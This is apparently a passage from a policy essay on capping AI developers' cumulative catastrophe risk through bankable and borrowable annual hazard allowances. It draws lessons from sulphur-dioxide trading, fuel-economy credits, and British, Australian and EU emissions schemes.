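Now suppose all the value lies in one prize, such as an AI model that puts the developer far ahead of its competitors, and winning it takes 0.8 in a single year. Using 0.25 a year then achieves nothing, so the developer will save up and spend the 0.8 all at once.

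Most real cases would combine the two. The last column of the table adds a prize worth 1 to the ordinary value.

| How the developer uses 1.0 | Ordinary value | Value with the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in each of four years | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 in one year, the rest spread over the other three | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| All in one year | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The prize only has to be worth more than 0.33, a sixth of what the developer would get by spreading the risk evenly, to make the jump more attractive.

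Impatience can produce a burst even without a prize. If the developer already holds the full 1.0 and discounts future value by 5% a year, it will use about 29% in the first year and 21% in the fourth. If it discounts by 50% a year, because it thinks being early matters a great deal, it will use 58% in the first year and 5% in the fourth. A one-in-three chance each year that the regulator will cancel its balance would have the same effect as the 50% discount rate.

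### Which case is AI development closer to?

So far AI companies have mostly competed through frequent releases, and no release has won the whole market. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI and its main competitors kept their customers. A lead has been valuable but short, which suggests a developer would rather use its allowance on many releases than save it for one.

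Some evidence also suggests that spending a lot at once brings diminishing returns. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. But it scores lower on Anthropic's capability index than o3, which OpenAI released two months later and made stronger mainly through reinforcement learning. This is only one comparison, and it concerns computing power rather than risk.

But a developer can't divide a model release into small amounts, as a power plant can with its emissions, so even a company that wanted to spread its risk would use its allowance in large chunks. Installing a scrubber also changes a plant's emissions in one large step, but the sulphur dioxide total was smooth partly because it combined thousands of generating units making different decisions at different times. With three or four AI developers, one company's jump would be obvious in the total.

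Having only a few developers wouldn't by itself lead them to spend their saved allowances at once. Liski and Montero studied a market for pollution permits with one very large holder and many small ones. A large holder with more permits than it needs holds back sales to raise the price, but it still spreads its own use over time. However, their model assumes that each further cut in pollution costs more than the last, which rules out any extra reward for taking a lot of risk at once.

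AI that automates AI research could be such a prize. If it speeds up research as much as Gan assumes, the first developer to build it might gain a permanent lead over its competitors. No company has yet gained such a lead. Past leads have been short, but people did most of the research in those years, so this is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of it.

A race would discourage a developer from saving up for a jump, but would give one that already has the savings a reason to jump at once. Suppose the developer in the example receives 0.25 a year instead of starting with 1.0, so it has to save until year 4 to reach 0.8. If there is a 30% chance each year that a competitor wins the prize first, the chance that the prize is still there in year 4 is only 34%. A developer that couldn't change its plan midway would then save up only for a prize worth at least about 0.97, almost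 three times as much as before. Under a halving schedule, however, developers may well already have the savings, because most allowances are issued early.

The evidence therefore suggests that holders will spend saved allowances gradually for now, with a real chance that they will spend them in bursts as AI research becomes automated. By then the annual ceilings would be at their lowest and the balances could be many times larger. A single-year maximum would work in either case. In the four-year example, a maximum of 0.5 would not restrict a developer that wanted to use 0.25 a year, but it would stop one that wanted to use 0.8 in a single year.

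### Finding out in advance

EPA recorded each account's allowance holdings and transfers, so researchers could check whether individual power companies used their saved allowances as steadily as the industry as a whole did. If many companies spent most of their balance within a year or two, the industry's steady total would give little reassurance to a regulator overseeing only a few companies.

For AI, the most useful data would link the risk of each new model to what the developer gained from it. For each release, assessors could record the estimated hazard, the extra revenue over the following year, and how long a competitor took to catch up. If a release with twice the hazard typically brought about 1.4 times the gain, as the square-root rule implies, developers would have reason to spread their risk across releases. If the most hazardous releases brought gains far out of proportion to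 their hazard, and leads began to last longer, a regulator should expect developers to save their allowances for a large release.

A regulator would learn much less from how developers used small balances. A developer that hoped to win a decisive lead couldn't do it with a balance of 0.1, so it would probably use those savings gradually, like everyone else.

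## Would borrowed allowance be repaid?

Borrowing allowance leaves a developer's lifetime hazard unchanged only if the developer repays it. A loan could still be worthwhile in some emergencies, because a developer has no saved allowance in year 1 and may later have used up whatever it saved.

### When a loan might be worth making

Suppose a developer with no banked allowance reaches year 2 of the halving example, when the ceiling is 0.5%. It runs a model with a state hazard of 0.4% a year, which exceeds year 3's ceiling of 0.25%. Its researchers think a stronger model could find the flaws that cause most of this hazard. Training that model would add 0.2%, bringing the total for year 2 to 0.6%, so the developer would have to borrow 0.1% from year 3.

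That leaves 0.15% for year 3. If the new tool works and cuts the hazard of everything in service to 0.1% a year, the developer can repay the loan and keep serving its customers. Without the loan, it could run its old model, which has a hazard of 0.4% a year, for only seven and a half months of year 3. If the tool fails, it can run that model for only four and a half months. So the loan is hardest to repay when the tool fails, which is also when the developer's models are most dangerous.

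A rival could also create a temporary need. Suppose a careless developer outside the regime would create 2% of hazard if it took the lead, and an extra 0.1% of hazard gives the regulated developer a one-in-ten chance of preventing this. Accepting the extra 0.1% then avoids an expected 0.2% of hazard.

That calculation doesn't depend on repayment, so it is an argument for raising the ceiling. The AI Futures Project would raise it if China sped up, and doesn't ask companies to make up for the extra risk later. Unlike a higher ceiling, a loan discourages developers from exaggerating the threat, because they expect to have to make up for the extra risk. But if the rival is under the same regime, it can borrow too. Two competitors that each borrow 0.1% to get ahead of the other may end up in the same relative positions, with 0.2% more hazard that year.

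### Three ways repayment can fail

Now suppose a developer borrows 0.5% in year 1 and incurs 1.5% in total.

**A catastrophe would prevent repayment.** Borrowing raises the chance of a catastrophe in year 1 from about 1.0% to 1.5%. The lifetime probability already accounts for the lost repayment, so the problem is the developer's incentives. A regulator can't punish a developer after an irreversible catastrophe, so the threat of a penalty in year 2 deters the developer from missing its repayment but not from taking reckless risks with the borrowed allowance.

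**The later ceilings are too small for repayment.** Repaying the 0.5% loan would use up year 2's entire ceiling, so a developer still running any hazardous model would exceed its limit on the first day of the year. A stronger model built with the loan would keep adding hazard for as long as it ran.

The regulator could spread repayment over all later years. Those years' ceilings add up to 1%, so repaying the borrowed 0.5% would halve each of them, the same as moving the schedule forward by one year. The developer would have to cut its hazard from 1.5% in year 1 to 0.25% in year 2, a reduction of five sixths. A developer that used its full ceiling each year without borrowing would have to cut its hazard only by half.

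**The regulator forgives the debt.** Enforcing repayment might mean switching off a model that millions of people use. A developer that borrowed because of a rival will probably still face that rival when the debt is due. In Gan's two-country model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so a leader that halted for a year to repay a loan would lose its whole lead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A regulator that had lent allowance to protect that lead would find it very hard to insist on the halt.

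### American fuel-economy credits

An American carmaker that misses the fuel-economy standard can cover the shortfall with credits it expects to earn in the next three model years. Congress set this rule in advance. The carmaker must give the government a plan showing how it will earn the credits, and if it doesn't earn them, the ordinary penalty applies.

The government has lowered the standard when large companies struggled to meet it. In the mid-1980s General Motors and Ford said they couldn't reach 27.5 miles per gallon and asked for relief. The government reduced the standard for model year 1986 to 26, which made shortfalls smaller and credits easier to earn. Chrysler, which had spent heavily to meet the higher figure, objected.

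Congress cut the penalty to zero in 2025, so a carmaker that borrowed credits for model year 2022 or later still owes them but pays nothing if it fails to earn them.

### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* limits the country's emissions through five-year carbon budgets. A government that exceeds one budget may borrow up to 1% of the next. The next budget then shrinks by the amount borrowed, with no interest added. The government must first take advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and it has 17 months after the budget period ends to decide. Parliament set these terms before the first budget period ended.

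No UK government has needed to borrow from a later carbon budget. According to the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024), emissions were below the limit in all three budgets completed so far. For 2018 to 2022, the government could have borrowed at most 19.5 million tons, but emissions were 391 million tons under the limit.

Governments' past decisions about whether to carry such surpluses forward give some idea of how they behave when they can loosen their own limits. In 2019 the surplus from the second budget was 384 million tons, and the committee's chairman argued against using any of it (Deben, in *Carry-forward of surplus emissions*). The committee had recommended the budgets on the assumption that nothing would carry over, and the surplus wasn't due to policy. The government carried 88 million tons forward anyway, the first time it had gone against the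 committee's advice (Gabbatiss, 2024, in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'*).

The UK government did promise to give up the 88 million tons if changes in how the country measures emissions didn't threaten the third budget. They didn't, and in 2024 the government left that amount out of its final assessment. It also declined to carry the new surplus forward. Carrying it forward would have enlarged the fourth budget by a fifth and allowed emissions to rise by around 15% from their 2022 level.

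These decisions are encouraging, but they required little sacrifice from the government. The country had met the third budget without the extra tons, and ministers expected to stay within the fourth with room to spare. Repaying a loan would require cuts that the government had already found difficult, and the government would have to enforce the repayment against itself.

### Australia's loans with interest

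Australia's Safeguard Mechanism sets an annual emissions limit, called a baseline, for each of about 200 large industrial sites. Baselines generally fall by 4.9% a year. The Australian Government's *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (Safeguard Mechanism) Amendment (Reforms) Rules 2023* set out the borrowing arrangements in May 2023, before the first year of the reformed scheme began.

A site may borrow up to 10% of its current baseline from the following year. Interest was 2% in the first two years and is now 10%. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Borrowing adjustment application guideline* (2026) gives the example of a metal company that has a baseline of 200,000 tons, emits 220,000 and borrows 20,000. The next year's baseline would have been 195,000 tons, but the regulator subtracts the loan and 2,000 tons of interest, leaving 173,000. If the company emits 220,000 tons again, it will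 be 47,000 tons over its limit instead of 25,000.

Only three sites borrowed in 2023–24, and the regulator cut their next baselines by the amount borrowed plus 2%, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights* (2026). Only one more site borrowed in 2024–25, although 141 sites exceeded their baselines that year. Most companies used carbon credits instead.

So far, Australia has recovered the allowance it lent. The deduction follows automatically from the loan, so the regulator doesn't have to make a second, unpopular decision a year later. But a borrower that can't cut its emissions can still comply by buying credits. An AI developer could do the same only if other developers had spare allowance and were allowed to sell it.

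A loan can also be cancelled or go unpaid. A site with a project to cut emissions can apply to have its compliance judged over up to five years. If that period includes the year of the loan, the regulator must cancel the loan, and the site is judged on its total emissions over the whole period instead. A borrower could go bankrupt. Three sites in one corporate group missed the 2024–25 deadline, with 317,000 tons uncovered, after the companies running them became insolvent. The regulator doesn't say that any of them had borrowed.

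### Europe's carmakers

The European Union changed its emissions rules for carmakers partway through 2025. A stricter limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars had taken effect that year. In April the European Commission proposed judging each manufacturer on its average over 2025 to 2027 instead of on each year, and the change became law in June, according to the Commission's *Cars and vans*. A manufacturer can therefore exceed its target in 2025 and make up for it by 2027, with no interest added to the excess and no separate maximum for any one year.

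The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/631 to include an additional flexibility* (2025) describes the change as a "one-off", made in response to "a request from stakeholders" and urgent enough to shorten the time national parliaments usually have to examine it.

Schwarzer's *CO₂ Balance 2025 of Car Manufacturers* reports that new cars averaged 98 grams per kilometre in 2025, against a target of 94. The trade publication EVMagz cites estimates that Volkswagen alone would have faced fines of €1.7 billion to €2.2 billion under the old rules. If sales and targets stayed the same, the industry would have to average 92 grams in 2026 and 2027 to bring its three-year average down to 94.

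That looks achievable. The campaign group Transport & Environment found in its *EV progress report* that three groups of manufacturers, with half the market between them, had already met the three-year target in 2025. On average, carmakers closed 55% of their remaining gap in the second half of that year. Their target also stays roughly level through 2027, an advantage that an AI developer on a halving schedule wouldn't have.

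A presentation published by the Council of the EU already includes a plan to repeat the "one-off" by averaging emissions over 2030 to 2032. In November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee also voted to lower the required emissions cut for new cars in 2035 from 100% to 87.5%, and the cut for vans in 2030 from 50% to 35%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the vote to heavy pressure from carmakers and governments. The vote wasn't final, and neither change would cancel what carmakers owe for 2025. But a manufacturer that falls short in 2027 now has good reason to ask for more time.

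### What safeguards can do

A regulator could charge interest, take collateral, keep loans small, or make the developer prove in advance that it could operate within the reduced ceiling. The table shows how each would affect the three failures.

| Safeguard | A catastrophe ends the account | Too little allowance left to repay | The regulator forgives the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | No help | Makes it worse | Little help |
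| Cash deposit | No help | No help | Makes default costly |
| Pledge to withdraw a named model | No help | Helps if the model's hazard covers the debt | Helps if an outside body controls the withdrawal |
| Low limit | Reduces the extra risk | Helps | Helps, because small debts are easier to enforce |
| Advance proof | No help | Helps most | Helps, by showing that repayment needn't halt the developer |

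**Interest** compensates the public for taking the risk sooner. Australia's 10% is well above the 2% a year worked out earlier for someone with 50 years to live. But if the regulator forgives loans with probability q and charges interest at rate i, the expected repayment on each unit is

(1 − q)(1 + i).

At 10% interest, a developer would on average repay less than it borrowed if the chance of forgiveness is above about 9%. Raising the rate makes forgiveness more likely, because the developer has more to repay. Even at 10%, the developer that borrowed 0.5% in year 1 would owe 0.55% in year 2, which is more than the entire ceiling for that year.

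**Collateral** would have to be worth more to the developer than defaulting. In the earlier cost example, cutting the last bit of hazard cost a developer up to $400 million per percentage point. At that rate, failing to repay 0.1 points would save about $40 million, so a $50 million deposit would be enough. But if repayment meant withdrawing a model that earned billions, the developer would rather lose the deposit. The public would get the money but still bear the extra hazard.

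The developer would do better to pledge a reduction in hazard. To secure a loan of 0.1%, it could name a model with a state hazard of 0.2% a year and agree to withdraw it for six months. An outside body could have the authority to withdraw the model, so that the regulator wouldn't have to decide again under pressure. A government could still overrule that body, but it would have to do so openly.

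**A low limit** is the only one of these safeguards that reduces the harm if the loan leads to a catastrophe. It also makes repayment easier, but a loan small enough to be safe may be too small for the emergency. If developers could borrow a tenth of the next year's ceiling, the developer that wanted a stronger model as a safety tool could borrow 0.025% in year 2, a quarter of what it needed. Under Britain's 1% limit, it could borrow 0.0025%.

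A developer could also borrow every year, even with a limit on each loan, and use each new loan to offset part of the repayment of the last. Australia's rules address this by calculating the next limit from the reduced baseline. An AI regulator could instead refuse a second loan until the developer had repaid the first.

**Advance proof** would have to be stricter than Australia's version. Australian borrowers must show that they will probably emit more than 100,000 tons in the following year, because a site that emits less would leave the scheme and escape the deduction, but they don't have to show that they can meet the lower baseline. An AI developer should have to show that it can stay within its reduced allowance even if its gamble fails. In the safety-tool example, it would need a plan for staying within 0.15% in year 3 if the tool failed, such as moving its customers to an older and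 safer model after four and a half months.

The developer could rehearse the plan before receiving the loan, perhaps by operating for a month at the reduced rate, in this case 0.0125%, with the stronger restrictions in place. A successful rehearsal would show the regulator that enforcing the debt wouldn't cut customers off, which would remove one of the main reasons to forgive it. But this evidence would still depend on the assessor's estimates, and a rehearsal couldn't reveal the hazard of a stronger model that didn't exist yet.

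### Evidence that would settle the question

The European carmakers will provide the best test of whether regulators forgive debts. By 2028 the Commission should know which manufacturers exceeded their three-year targets, and it will either fine them or excuse them. Australia is reviewing its scheme, including the borrowing rules, in 2026–27. A few more years of borrowing at 10% interest would show whether borrowers cut their emissions or mostly buy credits. Britain won't make its final assessment of the 2023 to 2027 budget until 2029, according to the UK government's *Annual statement of emissions for 2024*, and may well have another surplus.

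None of these cases involves a borrower whose activities could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so a regulator would also need evidence from AI developers. It could ask them to withdraw a widely used model for a month, then measure how much the estimated hazard fell and how many customers managed with the replacement. Developers that couldn't withdraw a model in an ordinary month would be unlikely to do so when they had to repay borrowed allowance.

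Assessors could also record every request for extra allowance and how long the developer expected to need it, then check back a year later. If most of the emergencies had passed and the developers could have operated within their reduced ceilings, small secured loans would be reasonable. If most developers were asking for another year, the regulator should treat any loan as a permanent increase in the cumulative budget.
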